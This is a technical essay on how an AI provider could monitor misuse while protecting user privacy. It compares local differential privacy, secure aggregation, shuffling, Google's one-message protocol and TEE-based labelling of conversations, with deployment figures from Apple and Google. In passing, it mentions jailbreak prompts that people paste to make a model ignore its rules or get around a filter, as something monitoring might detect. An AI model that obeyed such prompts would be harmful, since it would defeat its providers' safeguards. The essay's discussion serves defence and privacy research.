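Imagine a server trying to tell a population in which a share $\pi$ of users are misusers from one in which nobody is. Local DP requires each phone's report to be almost as likely whichever answer is true. Changing the population from "no misusers" to "a share $\pi$" therefore changes the probability of any particular report by a relative amount of roughly $\varepsilon\pi$ at most, when ε is small. The evidence from one report grows with the square of that amount, and the evidence from $n$ separate reports adds up to about

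$$n\,\varepsilon^2\pi^2$$

The server can reliably tell the two populations apart only if this is well above 1. In the running example at ε = 1, it is 100 million times one in 100 million, which is 1. The smallest share the server can detect is therefore around $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, or $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ users, whatever the phones send.

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) proved in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* that, when ε is small, local privacy reduces the effective number of people in a survey with $d$ possible answers from $n$ to about $n\varepsilon^2/d$. Their companion paper, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013), gives a more general limit of $n\varepsilon^2$ for ε below 1. At ε = 0.1, a survey of 100 million people is at most about as precise as an ordinary survey of one million.

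The theorem assumes that each report satisfies the privacy guarantee by itself. It also covers protocols that adapt, for example by choosing what to ask one phone after seeing the noisy answers of others, so adapting doesn't avoid the limit. Duchi and colleagues also showed that Warner's method, slightly modified, achieves the best possible rate. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026) gives the exact minimum error for unbiased estimates when each phone sends one report. With two possible answers, this minimum is identical to the formula above, so not even a constant-factor improvement is possible.

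A bound of this type often describes the worst case, but under local privacy the error is about as large for rare behaviour. In ordinary statistics, rare behaviour is easier to measure because rare events produce small fluctuations. If the 100 million users were a random sample from a larger population, the number of misusers among them would vary by only about ±100. Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation*, proved that local privacy removes this advantage. The achievable error in the estimated share is about the same whether the true share is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2. Their result also covers several weaker definitions of privacy.

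Allowing a small probability δ that the guarantee fails doesn't help much either. Bassily and Smith, in *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (2015), found the same limit on accuracy with δ as without it, for every meaningful value of δ. The remaining ways to improve accuracy are a larger ε, more users, or an intermediary that mixes or adds up the reports before the provider sees them. With an intermediary, the individual reports no longer have to be safe for the provider to read.

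### Counting over a list of harms

A provider would usually want to count more than one kind of misuse. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 categories, from phishing to fake invoices, and each phone stores the category that best describes its owner's use. A *frequency oracle* is a protocol that can estimate the number of users in any category.

The obvious way to extend randomised response to a list of categories is for the phone to send its true category with some probability and a random other category the rest of the time. This works badly for long lists because the variance grows in proportion to the number of categories, as the tutorial *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) explains. With 1,000 categories and ε = 1, the error for each category would be about ±184,000 users.

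A better method is to write the category as a row of 1,000 bits, with a 1 in that category's position and 0 everywhere else, and randomise each bit separately. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017) introduced a version in which the phone keeps the 1 with probability one half and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. The server treats each position as a separate yes-or-no question. The error is about ±19,200 users per category, roughly twice that of a single question, and does not depend on the number of categories.

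The row of bits can get long, so other protocols compress it. In *local hashing*, the phone picks a random function that sorts all the categories into a few buckets, then reports the function and a noisy version of the bucket its own category falls into. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) puts the best number of buckets at about $e^{\varepsilon}+1$, or four at ε = 1. Many categories share a bucket under any one function, but different phones use different functions, so the server can separate the categories in the totals. According to Pan's bound, the average error across a long list can't fall much below what these methods achieve.

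Checking many categories also makes a false alarm more likely. Among 1,000 unused categories, several will appear to have 40,000 or more users by luck. To keep the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%, the server should ignore any category with an estimate below roughly 75,000 users. A category that actually has 10,000 users has almost no chance of reaching that threshold.

### Strings nobody has listed

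The provider may want to find strings it doesn't already know, such as the name of a new scam kit or a phrase that people have started pasting into prompts to get around a filter. Finding every string that many users hold, without a list of candidates, is called the *heavy hitters* problem.

A frequency oracle can in principle solve it by testing every possible string, but there are too many to test. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gives the example of ten-letter words with capital and small letters, of which there are $52^{10}$, or more than 100 million billion.

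*Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (Bun, Nelson and Stemmer, 2017) describes a way to find common strings without testing every possible one. A public function assigns a number to every string. Each noisy report pairs a string's number with the character at one position, and the reports together cover every position. For each number, the server finds the most common character at each position and joins these characters into a candidate string. This recovers a common string provided that no other common string has the same number. The server then checks the few candidates with an ordinary frequency oracle.

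Apple used a similar method to find new words. When someone typed "Despacito", the phone sent a noisy version of the word and a noisy version of a fragment such as "sp", tagged with a small number computed from the whole word. Fragments with the same tag probably came from the same word, so the server could match them to piece together new words.

No such search can find a string that only one person holds. If that person had typed something else, the reports would have looked almost the same, which is exactly what the privacy guarantee promises. Bun and colleagues put the unavoidable worst-case error, for $n$ users and a set $X$ of possible strings, at around

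$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{n\log|X|}$$

leaving aside a constant factor. For ten-letter words, 100 million users and ε = 1, the expression comes to about 63,000 users.

Free text is unsuitable for these methods mainly because they count exact matches. Ten thousand people asking for a phishing email will write nearly ten thousand different prompts, so almost every count will be one. The method might find a widely copied jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules, but only if people paste the same words. Otherwise, a classifier first has to assign each prompt to a category that someone has already thought of. Length is a lesser difficulty. A thousand-letter prompt is a hundred times as long as a ten-letter word, but the error is only ten times as large because it grows with the square root of length.

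### Answering the same question every day

The figures so far are for one report per user. A monitoring system needs repeated reports to stay up to date, and each one uses more of the privacy budget.

If a phone reports the answer to the same question every day for thirty days, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the budgets add up to ε = 30 in the worst case. The factor $e^{30}$ is about 11 trillion, so the formal guarantee is meaningless. If the true answer stays the same, a misuser's phone reports yes on about 22 days and a harmless user's phone on about 8. Anyone who can link the thirty reports can recover the true answer by majority vote about 99.6% of the time.

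The provider could instead divide a monthly budget of ε = 1 into thirty equal parts. Each daily count would have an error of about ±300,000 users. Averaging the thirty counts would reduce the error to ±55,000, which is still nearly six times the error from asking once a month.

RAPPOR deals with repetition through *memoisation*. The phone or browser generates a noisy answer once, stores it, and reuses it as long as the true answer stays the same, so thirty copies reveal no more than the first. Since a long stored answer could itself act as an identifier, RAPPOR adds a second layer of fresh noise to each report. Someone who collects enough reports can average away the second layer but not the first.

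Reusing a stored noisy answer protects information that rarely changes. When the true answer does change, the phone switches to the stored answer for the new value. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, the two stored answers differ on about 61% of phones. On those phones, the switch reveals when the owner's behaviour changed, even if it doesn't prove in which direction. Adding fresh noise to each report can obscure the date, but not indefinitely. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people their age in days, which changes predictably every day. They suggest stopping collection after a set number of reports or adding progressively more noise.

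This weakness would also let the provider measure changes in misuse more accurately. Suppose that phones send their stored answers without the second layer, and that 2,000 harmless users become misusers between one month and the next. Everyone else's phone repeats its old answer, so the noise in those answers cancels out when the provider subtracts one month's total from the other's. The provider could then measure the rise to within about 60 users, compared with 13,600 if every phone used fresh noise. But this accuracy depends on the provider being able to see which phones changed their answers, so users would lose protection when they become misusers and have most to hide.

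### What Google and Apple built

The first large deployment had a purpose similar to misuse monitoring. Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage without the owner's consent, and Google wanted to know which sites benefited. Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics sent about 14 million RAPPOR reports a day. Each browser used two hash functions to turn its homepage address into a string of 128 bits, then added noise. The privacy budget was ε = 0.53 for one report. By the paper's formula, it was about 2 for any number of reports on an unchanged homepage.

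Google checked the reports against 8,616 candidate addresses. Fewer than 0.5% appeared often enough to be detected, although these accounted for about 85% of all homepages. The analysis found 31 unexpected sites, some of which may simply have been popular. A site was detectable only if it was the homepage on more than about 14,000 browsers, or 0.1% of those reporting. This threshold grows with the square root of the number of reports, so for 100 million users it would be around 37,000, and a hijacker with 10,000 victims would go unnoticed.

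Erlingsson and colleagues also detected a malicious program among the processes running on 10,133 Windows computers, and estimated that it appeared in 2.6% of the reports. That is 260 times the rate of misuse in the running example, and they knew which program name to test for.

Apple's 2017 system reached hundreds of millions of users. It counted the use of 2,600 emoji and looked through 250,000 web domains for sites that drained the battery, with ε = 4 in both cases. It also discovered words missing from the phone's dictionary, including "bruh", "wyd" and "Mayweather", a boxer's name. Unexpectedly, it found "lov" and "kno", which many people seemed to type because they had accidentally pressed the suggestion that contained their unfinished word.

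The privacy unit was a single event, such as typing one emoji, and Apple set a daily limit on reports. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the software apart to find the limits. Each report used ε = 1 or 2, but the settings allowed a total ε of 16 a day across four features. The allowance was renewed daily, unused amounts rolled over, and there was no lifetime cap, so the permitted total after thirty days was 480. One of the four features didn't seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day, while an iPhone could reach 14. Tang and colleagues found that the daily allowance had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software.

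Apple's defence is that nobody should be able to combine a user's reports. Its servers discard IP addresses, and it says it can't tell whether two records came from the same person. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes the budget as applying to each "donation", with a strict limit on how many a user makes. If the records are unlinkable, the worst-case total greatly overstates the risk. But users have to trust Apple to discard the links, and local DP was meant to protect them without their having to trust the company that receives the data. Tang and colleagues' complaint that Apple hadn't published its limits is harder to answer, since users can't judge a guarantee without knowing how strong it is.

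Apple now uses differential privacy to study how people use Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. For Genmoji, which generates custom emoji from a short description, Apple polls phones whose users have opted in, asking whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. A phone may send the true answer, name a different fragment or report no match. Apple says it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

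Apple's announcement doesn't give ε, but we can roughly estimate it from the threshold. To detect a few hundred people, the error has to be around 100. With randomised response on 100 million phones, that would require an ε of about 9. If Apple polls only half a million phones at a time, ε = 4 would be enough. These are very different privacy guarantees, and users can't tell from the announcement which one, if either, they are getting.

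Apple also acknowledges that polling for fragments doesn't work for longer sentences or emails. For these, it uses a language model to write invented messages, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to some of the phones. Each phone compares them with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy report of the closest match. Apple learns which invented messages most often resemble real ones, and can then write variations of them and repeat the process.

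A provider could do the same with invented phishing prompts and no longer depend on exact matches. But each phone picks the nearest message on offer, even if none is close, so a new kind of misuse would add to the count of whichever known topic it most resembles. The list of harms would be more flexible, but the provider would still have to write it, and the error in each count would still grow with the square root of the number of users.

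Google has since chosen a different design for studying AI use. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that results are less useful under local DP than under central DP. Their system adds the noise after aggregation, inside sealed server hardware.

### How common a harm has to be

Measuring a known misuse is the one monitoring job of the five that local DP can do reasonably well, as long as the misuse is common and changes slowly. With 100 million users and one report each at ε = 1, the provider could estimate a misuse that involves a million people to within about 1%. To detect a 20% rise between two months, with the rise twice as large as the noise, it would need about 136,000 misusers initially, or 1 in 740 users. At ε = 4, it would need about 19,500, or 1 in 5,100. The example's 10,000 misusers are too few in both cases.

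The size of the user base also matters. A company with one million users and the same 1-in-10,000 rate has 100 misusers, and its error at ε = 1 is ±960. Small providers, or a large provider that wants separate figures for each country, would get estimates that are almost entirely noise. A scam campaign can also grow and disappear within a week, before the next monthly report, and more frequent reports would use up the privacy budget.

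Local DP doesn't help stop a single request, because a filter on the phone can do that without reporting anything. It can discover only short strings that tens of thousands of people type in the same way. Linking accounts run by the same operator is harder than with ordinary logs, because the protection depends on keeping reports unlinked. Reports from 400 operators with 25 accounts each look like reports from 10,000 unrelated people. At ε = 1, a "yes" report can't justify acting against an individual, because the phones of almost 27 million harmless users would also have sent one.

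## Secure aggregation: learning the total and nothing else

Local DP needs so much noise because the provider can read every phone's report. Secure aggregation hides the individual reports, so the phones can send their true labels, and only the total needs noise.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose the classifiers on three phones, A, B and C, have produced the labels 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means "flagged". The phones do their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 102 becomes 2 and −69 becomes 31. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, or mask, that the server doesn't know: 37 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 58 for B and C. In each pair, the phone whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its label, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

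| Phone | Label | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +37 +12 | 50 |
| B | 0 | −37 +58 | 21 |
| C | 1 | −12 −58 | 31 |

The server adds 50, 21 and 31 to get 102, which becomes 2. Each mask went in once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the labels remain. The server can't learn A's label from the 50 alone. A would also have sent 50 if its label were 0 and its masks added up to 50 instead of 49, which is just as likely. Even if C's owner gives the server 12 and 58, the server learns only that A and B have one flag between them, because it still doesn't know the 37.

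Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so they have to agree on their masks through the server they are hiding them from. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) solves this with standard public-key cryptography. Each phone keeps a private key and sends the others a public one. Any two phones can then compute the same secret number, each using its own private key and the other's public key. The server can't compute this number from the public keys it relayed. The phones expand the secret into as many masks as they need, so a short exchange is enough to hide a list of a million counts.

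### When a phone disappears

Suppose C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks but before sending its number. The server gets 50 + 21 = 71, although A and B have only one flag between them. The extra 70 is the sum of the masks they shared with C, 12 and 58. The server could ask A and B for these masks, but B might disconnect before answering, and the server would then have to start another round of recovery for B.

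Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having each phone split its private key into pieces before anyone reports and give one piece to every other phone. Any group of phones above a set size can combine their pieces to rebuild the key, but the pieces held by a smaller group reveal nothing about it. When C disappears, the server collects enough pieces from the remaining phones to rebuild C's key, uses it to work out 12 and 58, and subtracts them to get the correct total of 1.

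But C may only have been slow. If its 31 arrives after the server has worked out C's masks, the server can calculate 31 + 12 + 58 = 101 and read C's label, 1. A dishonest server could do this to anyone by falsely reporting a dropout.

Each phone therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody, and splits that one into pieces as well. If C's private mask is 45, it sends 76 instead of 31. After the deadline, the server can ask for the pieces of C's private key if C dropped out, or the pieces of its private mask if C reported. Honest phones never hand over both. If C's 76 arrives late, the server can remove the shared masks and get 46, but it can't tell whether that is 1 + 45 or 0 + 46. A server could still cheat by telling some phones that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't. One version of the protocol guards against this by having the phones sign the list of survivors and check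 each other's signatures before they release any pieces.

The protection adds relatively little data when each phone reports a long list of numbers. With 1,024 phones that each report about a million numbers, a phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Large groups are harder because every phone has to deal with every other one, and 100 million phones form about 5 million billion pairs. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues made each phone's work grow far more slowly with the size of the group in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*. The phones still have to take part in several rounds and wait for each other between rounds.

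### Splitting a report between two servers

Phones don't need to coordinate if two organisations run a server each. In Prio, a system that the cryptographers Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each phone splits its label into two random-looking shares that add up to the label, and sends one to each server. Again modulo 100, A might send 64 to the first server and 37 to the second, B might send 15 and 85, and C might send 92 and 9. The first server's shares add up to 71 and the second's to 31, which together make 102, or 2. If a phone never reports, there are no leftover masks to remove.

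The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is turning this approach into a common protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, an October 2026 draft that is not yet a standard. The phone encrypts one share for a server called the Leader and the other for a server called the Helper. It sends both to the Leader, which forwards the Helper's share but cannot open it. Each server adds up its own shares and sends the result to the Collector, the party that wants the total. The phone also attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden number is in the allowed range. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the proof's format.

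An AI company could act as both Leader and Collector and have an outside organisation run the Helper. Users would then depend on that organisation to refuse if the company asked for its shares. If the two organisations pooled their shares, they could read every report, and users would have no obvious way of finding out. A court with authority over both could presumably force them to pool the shares. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that this can also happen by accident, because if both servers keep unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can reconstruct the reports. A single dishonest server can't read anyone's label, but it can change the total by any amount.

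The Helper also costs money to run. *Heli* (Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) shifts almost all the work to one server. Compared with earlier systems, its light server does 150,000 times less computation and its heavy server does 34 times more. This arrangement suits a small charity running the light server and a large AI company running the heavy one quite well.

Neither arrangement hides who sent a report. The Leader can see the IP address each report comes from, so if phones report only after flagging their owners, it can tell who was flagged without reading the reports. To prevent this, every phone has to either report on a regular schedule, whether or not it has flagged its owner, or send its reports through a proxy that removes the address.

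### What an exact total gives away

If a provider asks for the number of flagged users at a firm with 12 employees and the answer is 12, the provider has learned every employee's label.

Large groups don't fully solve this. Suppose 5,000 people have 31 flags between them in May. In June one more person joins, nobody else's label changes, and the total rises to 32. Anyone who knows who joined can then work out that person's label.

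The draft protocol has several rules against such tricks. Neither server releases a total for fewer than an agreed number of reports. The servers count each report only once and reject late additions to a group after releasing its total. This prevents someone from subtracting two totals of the same reports, but not from comparing May with June. In one mode, the Leader chooses which reports go into a group, so it could fill a group with many reports from the same person.

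Differential privacy covers all of these cases, however the provider chose the group and whatever else it knows.

### Noise in very small shares

If one party adds the noise, it has to see the exact total first. The phones can avoid this by each adding a small part of the noise before they mask their labels.

When independent random numbers are added together, their variances add up too. For a total with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each of $n$ phones can therefore contribute noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$. A standard choice of noise for counts is a random whole number $Z$ with

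$$\Pr[Z=k]=\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\;e^{-\varepsilon|k|}$$

This distribution can be split exactly into $n$ independent parts, so that

$$Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(U_i-V_i)$$

where phone $i$ draws $U_i$ and $V_i$ from a negative binomial distribution with shape $1/n$ and ratio $e^{-\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1, the noise in the total has a typical size of 1.4, the same as under central DP.

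With 100 million phones, almost every phone draws a noise share of zero, and on average only about one phone adds any noise at all. A phone's own noise therefore gives its owner practically no protection. This would fail under local DP, which relies on that noise to protect the owner, but it works here because the masks hide everything except the total.

If a phone drops out, its noise is missing from the total, and dishonest phones may add none. Each phone can add twice its share of the variance, so that the total still has enough noise if half the phones drop out or add none. If all of them do report, the error rises from ±1.4 to ±1.9. The two-server design has the same ±1.9 error if each server adds the full amount of noise to its own total, and the guarantee then holds even if one server is dishonest.

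In the running example, local DP at ε = 1 counted 10,000 misusers with an error of ±9,600. Secure aggregation with shared noise reduces this error to ±1.4, a factor of nearly 7,000. It also makes smaller groups measurable, since a company with one million users and 100 misusers gets the same error of ±1.4 instead of ±960. If the provider splits a monthly budget of ε = 1 across thirty daily totals, each total has an error of about ±42, compared with ±300,000 under local DP.

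This leaves the classifier as the main source of error, since an exact total still includes the phones' mistakes. For the earlier example classifier, chance variation in the flags moves the corrected estimate by about ±350, and a small error in the assumed false positive rate can double it.

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has benefited from adding noise later, though it used sealed server hardware instead of masks. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company looks for new words that many people type. The old system added noise on each phone, at ε = 10 per day. It took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. The new one adds noise to the combined counts, at ε of about 1.1 per week, and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Its privacy guarantee is much stronger, though some of the improvement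 in results must come from the larger number of phones it reached.

### Shuffling

In the *shuffle model*, the intermediary is a shuffler, which mixes the answers instead of adding them up. Each phone first randomises its answer, as under local DP, but only slightly. The shuffler collects the answers, removes anything that shows where they came from and passes them in mixed order to the provider, which can then count the 100 million anonymous answers.

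Each answer is then hidden among other people's false ones. At a local budget of $\varepsilon_0=8$, a phone lies only about once in 3,000 times, but that still makes about 33,500 harmless phones answer yes. One more or one fewer yes is hard to notice among them. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar proved in 2021 that the budget for the shuffled collection is at most

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_0}+1}\left(\frac{8\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon_0}\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{8e^{\varepsilon_0}}{n}\right)\right)$$

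as long as $\varepsilon_0$ isn't too large for the number of phones. With 100 million phones and δ of one in a billion, the limit is about 12.5.

For $\varepsilon_0=8$, the large fraction inside the inner brackets is about 0.205 and the other terms barely change the result, so ε is about 0.19. The provider's count has an error of ±180. Local DP alone would give an error of more than ±50,000 for the same ε.

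The table compares the methods when each has an ε of about 1 against anyone who sees only what the provider is supposed to see.

| Method | Whom users have to trust | Error in the count of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Local DP | Nobody else | ±9,600 |
| Shuffling, with $\varepsilon_0=12$ on each phone | The shuffler | ±25 |
| Secure aggregation with shared noise | Enough of the other phones, or one of two servers | ±1.4 to ±1.9 |
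| Central DP | The provider | ±1.4 |

If the shuffler works with the provider, users are protected only by the weak noise their own phones add. At $\varepsilon_0=8$, about 23% of the people whose phones answered yes would be misusers, compared with 0.01% of the population. A yes wouldn't prove that someone was a misuser, but investigators would be tempted to use the list of people whose phones gave one. *Amplification by Shuffling without Shuffling* (2023) describes a scheme that avoids relying on one intermediary by splitting a decryption key among the members of many small committees of users' devices. The server can decrypt the reports assigned to a committee only if enough of that committee's members cooperate.

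### Google's one-message protocol

The main practical problem with pairwise masks is waiting for enough phones. If 10 phones become available per second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then the first may have gone offline. In May 2026 Gascón and Raykova announced a system in which each phone only has to send one message. They don't name the protocol, but the design matches the one in *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), which they had already published with three Google colleagues.

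Each phone generates its own key instead of agreeing on masks with other phones. Suppose the three phones in the small example generate 20, 45 and 71. They add these to their labels and send 21, 45 and 72, which add up to 138, or 38 modulo 100. The keys add up to 136, or 36 modulo 100. If someone gives the server only this sum of the keys, it can calculate the total of the labels, 38 − 36 = 2, without learning any single key.

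The real encryption is more elaborate but has the same structure. Phone $i$ encrypts its list of counts $x_i$ with its key $k_i$ as

$$c_i=a\,k_i+t\,e_i+x_i$$

Here $a$ is a public random value, $t$ is a fixed number larger than any possible total, and $e_i$ is a small random error. The errors make it infeasible to work back from $c_i$ to the key, for the same reason that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or lattices, are hard. Adding up all the messages gives

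$$\sum c_i=a\sum k_i+t\sum e_i+\sum x_i$$

Once the server knows the sum of the keys, it can subtract the first term and divide the result by $t$. The remainder is the total, $\sum x_i$.

The server gets the sum of the keys from a committee, which in Google's system consists of other users' phones. Before the collection starts, the committee members jointly create a public key, and each keeps a part of the matching private key. Every reporting phone encrypts its own $k_i$ with the public key and includes it in its one message. The server can add up these encrypted keys without decrypting them. At the end, it sends the encrypted sum to the committee, which can decrypt it if enough members cooperate. The keys are short however many things the phones are counting, so committee members have little to do. In tests by Bell-Clark and colleagues, each member of a 100-member committee exchanged about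 124 KB.

Users have to trust that at least half the committee isn't working with the server. How safe that is depends on how the members are chosen. *OPA* (2024), which describes a rival one-message protocol, calculates the risk for committees drawn at random. If 1% of all phones are malicious, a committee of 50 has at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of being about one-third malicious. If an adversary controls 40% of all phones, the chance that half of a committee of 100 is corrupt is about 3%. Those odds don't hold if the server can pick the members itself, and *Willow* doesn't specify how to choose them.

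A dishonest server could also try to get the committee to decrypt a particular phone's key. In the stronger version of the protocol, other parties check a public record to confirm that the encrypted sum includes each of the listed phones exactly once. The server can still leave phones out, or add invented ones and subtract their known values afterwards, so the total needs noise here too. In Google's system, the committee helps unlock a total that already contains differential-privacy noise.

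Someone who controls a phone and can see what the server receives can mount a subtler attack. They wait for the other phones' encrypted keys, then submit the negative of the sum of all but one. When the keys are added, everything cancels except the victim's key, which the committee unknowingly decrypts. Each phone therefore has to prove that it knows the key it is sending. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on *Willow*, showed that the original security argument had a gap because these proofs need a stronger property than *Willow* had required, and they closed it.

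Google publishes the code for the server's part of the protocol and runs it inside an attested trusted execution environment. Other systems of this kind decrypt individual reports inside such an environment and rely on the hardware to keep them secret. Google's protocol keeps the reports encrypted even inside the environment, so an attacker who breaks into the hardware finds only ciphertexts and the total.

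### What Google has measured and what it has announced

Bell-Clark and colleagues measured the protocol's upload size and computing time on test data. A phone that reports 1,000 counts uploads 53 KB, and one that reports 100,000 uploads 494 KB. Encryption takes a few milliseconds. The proof takes up to 1.8 seconds, but the phone can prepare it before it has anything to report.

The server needs up to 0.4 seconds to check each phone's proof, more than 100 times as long as the earlier protocol Flamingo spends on each phone, but it can check phones in parallel as they arrive. At the cloud prices that Bell-Clark and colleagues use, computing time for a million phones costs less than 50 cents. For the 100 million phones in the running example, each collection would take about $45 of computing time and about 5 terabytes of uploads.

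The outside checkers have more work to do. If 10,000 of them split the work for 100 million phones without any overlap, each would need more than an hour. In *WillowFold*, they instead check one short proof about the whole sum. For 8 million phones, the proof is smaller than 60 KB and takes less than a second to check, which is about 100,000 times less work than in *Willow*.

Gascón and Raykova write that Android's SafetyCore will use the new system to evaluate how well its tools work, including their true positive rate. Developers could then adjust the tools' thresholds without seeing the content that set off a warning.

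Google has announced a plan for SafetyCore and published benchmarks for the protocol. It has not published any error rate for a SafetyCore classifier obtained this way, nor the ε, the size of the committees or the number of phones involved. The ε and the committee size would matter a great deal to users because they determine how strong the protection is. It is also odd to expect a true positive rate from a sum of classifier outputs. Calculating that rate on a phone requires a record of the harmful items the classifier missed, which has to come from another source, such as a user's report.

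### Somebody has to choose what to count

A sum is useful only if each position in the list counts the same thing on every phone. The provider therefore has to write the list before the first report, deciding, for example, that position 1 stands for phishing and position 2 for fake invoices, and every phone needs a classifier that can tell them apart. The list can be long. With 1,000 kinds of misuse in each of 200 countries, it has 200,000 positions, and each phone would upload about 1 MB, based on the figures in *Willow*.

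The provider also can't use old totals to answer a new question. If it learns of a new scam in June, the totals for May won't include a count of that scam. The provider has to build a classifier, send it to the phones and wait for new reports, which can cover May only if the phones have kept that month's conversations.

This kind of monitoring would have missed the app studio with the 4,700 invented dating personas, because a classifier would probably have counted its conversations as ordinary roleplay. The roleplay total would have risen slightly, and no one could have broken it down to find out why.

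## Analysing conversations inside sealed server hardware

Secure aggregation can count only what the phones have labelled. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the provider label the text on a server without its staff being able to read it. The provider can then change the labels without updating every phone. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a working system of this kind. Google runs it for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech, to learn whether people record reminders, business meetings or something else. Google isn't looking for misuse, but a provider could count phishing attempts in the same way.

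### One upload, from phone to total

Suppose someone turns on Recorder's "Improve for everyone" setting and dictates a reminder to call the insurance office. The phone first fetches an encryption key from a key service, a program that itself runs in a TEE. It accepts the key only if a public log lists both that exact program and the *access policy*, which specifies the programs allowed to process the transcript, the order in which they run and privacy settings such as ε. Cheu and colleagues, who describe the design, use the log to stop Google from secretly giving one phone a different policy from everyone else's.

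The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy and uploads both. It can then go offline, because it doesn't have to wait for other phones.

Later, Google starts a labelling program inside another TEE. This program sends the key service its attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what is running. The key service compares the statement with the policy and releases the decryption key only if they match. The phone therefore has to check only the key service, which checks the other programs.

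Inside the TEE, Gemma 3 4B, an openly available Google language model with about 4 billion parameters, processes the transcript and outputs an answer to a question about it. If the question is what the topic is, the answer here might be "reminder". The model handles one upload at a time, and the program resets it between uploads so that nothing carries over from one person's text to the next. Other programs count the labels, add noise to the counts and withhold any label with too few uploads. In an example from Tandon's June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, reminders and business meetings appear in the results but an alien encounter does not.

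Google needs one more key to read the final counts. The key service releases it only after recording that these uploads have gone into a result. If Google restarted the service to erase that record, it would also erase the decryption keys, because both are held in the same memory.

### Changing the question

The policy fixes the noise and the number of results an upload may contribute to, but Google can give the model a new prompt at any time. Even a prompt such as "Is this Alice's transcript?" would reveal very little, since the noise would hide a single yes.

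For misuse monitoring, this is a big improvement on a fixed list. A provider that learns of a new scam in June could run a query about it that day, and include May's conversations if their keys hadn't expired. The system can also publish labels that nobody listed in advance, if enough uploads receive the same one, and Google plans to add private clustering. But Google's sample policy lets each upload contribute to only one result, so a provider that had already used May's uploads to count phishing couldn't analyse them again for the new scam.

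The log doesn't show the prompt either. That helps the provider, because scammers can't test wordings against the prompt as they could against a classifier on their own phones. But users can't tell from the log whether the provider is asking about phishing or about trade unions.

Every number that leaves the TEE needs noise, even one that looks like a technical setting. For example, the system limits how many categories a single upload can count towards, and it sets that limit at the 83rd percentile of a sample. If it used the exact percentile, Google could find out whether Alice's upload falls into one category or two by grouping it with 82 fake uploads that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two. Alice's upload would be the 83rd of 100, so the limit would equal the number of categories her upload falls into. Cheu and colleagues therefore add noise to the percentile as well.

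### One upload is not one person

Google used ε = 1 for the Recorder results. Lagzdin and Ramage call this a "user-level" guarantee, but in the system Cheu and colleagues describe, the privacy unit is a single upload. The two guarantees are the same only if each person uploads once in the period. A team that wants to protect everything a person does in a week has to schedule one upload per person for that week.

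Suppose instead that someone uploads 30 recordings of therapy sessions in a month. At ε = 1, the noise in the count is typically one or two, which is enough to hide one recording but not 30. With δ at one in a billion, a standard rule withholds any label with a noisy count below about 21, so one person's 30 uploads could cause the system to publish a label that applies to nobody else.

Counting uploads is also a poor way to count people. If one of the 10,000 misusers in the running example has 200 conversations about phishing, the total rises by 200, and the provider can't tell that person from 200 separate misusers. Google plans to address both problems by putting an ID inside the encrypted part of each upload. A program in a TEE could then group each person's uploads by week and limit each group's combined influence, without Google seeing the ID.

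### The cost of labelling everyone

As of June 2026, Google's production systems used only CPUs, ran Gemma 3 4B and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch, according to Tandon. In the running example, a batch with one conversation from each of 100,000 users would include about ten misusers. Even with perfect labels, that number would vary by about ±3 from batch to batch, while the privacy noise would add only ±1.4. Scaling up from one batch to 100 million users would give an estimate of 10,000 ± 3,400. A thousand such batches would cover everyone, and their combined privacy noise would be only about ±43.

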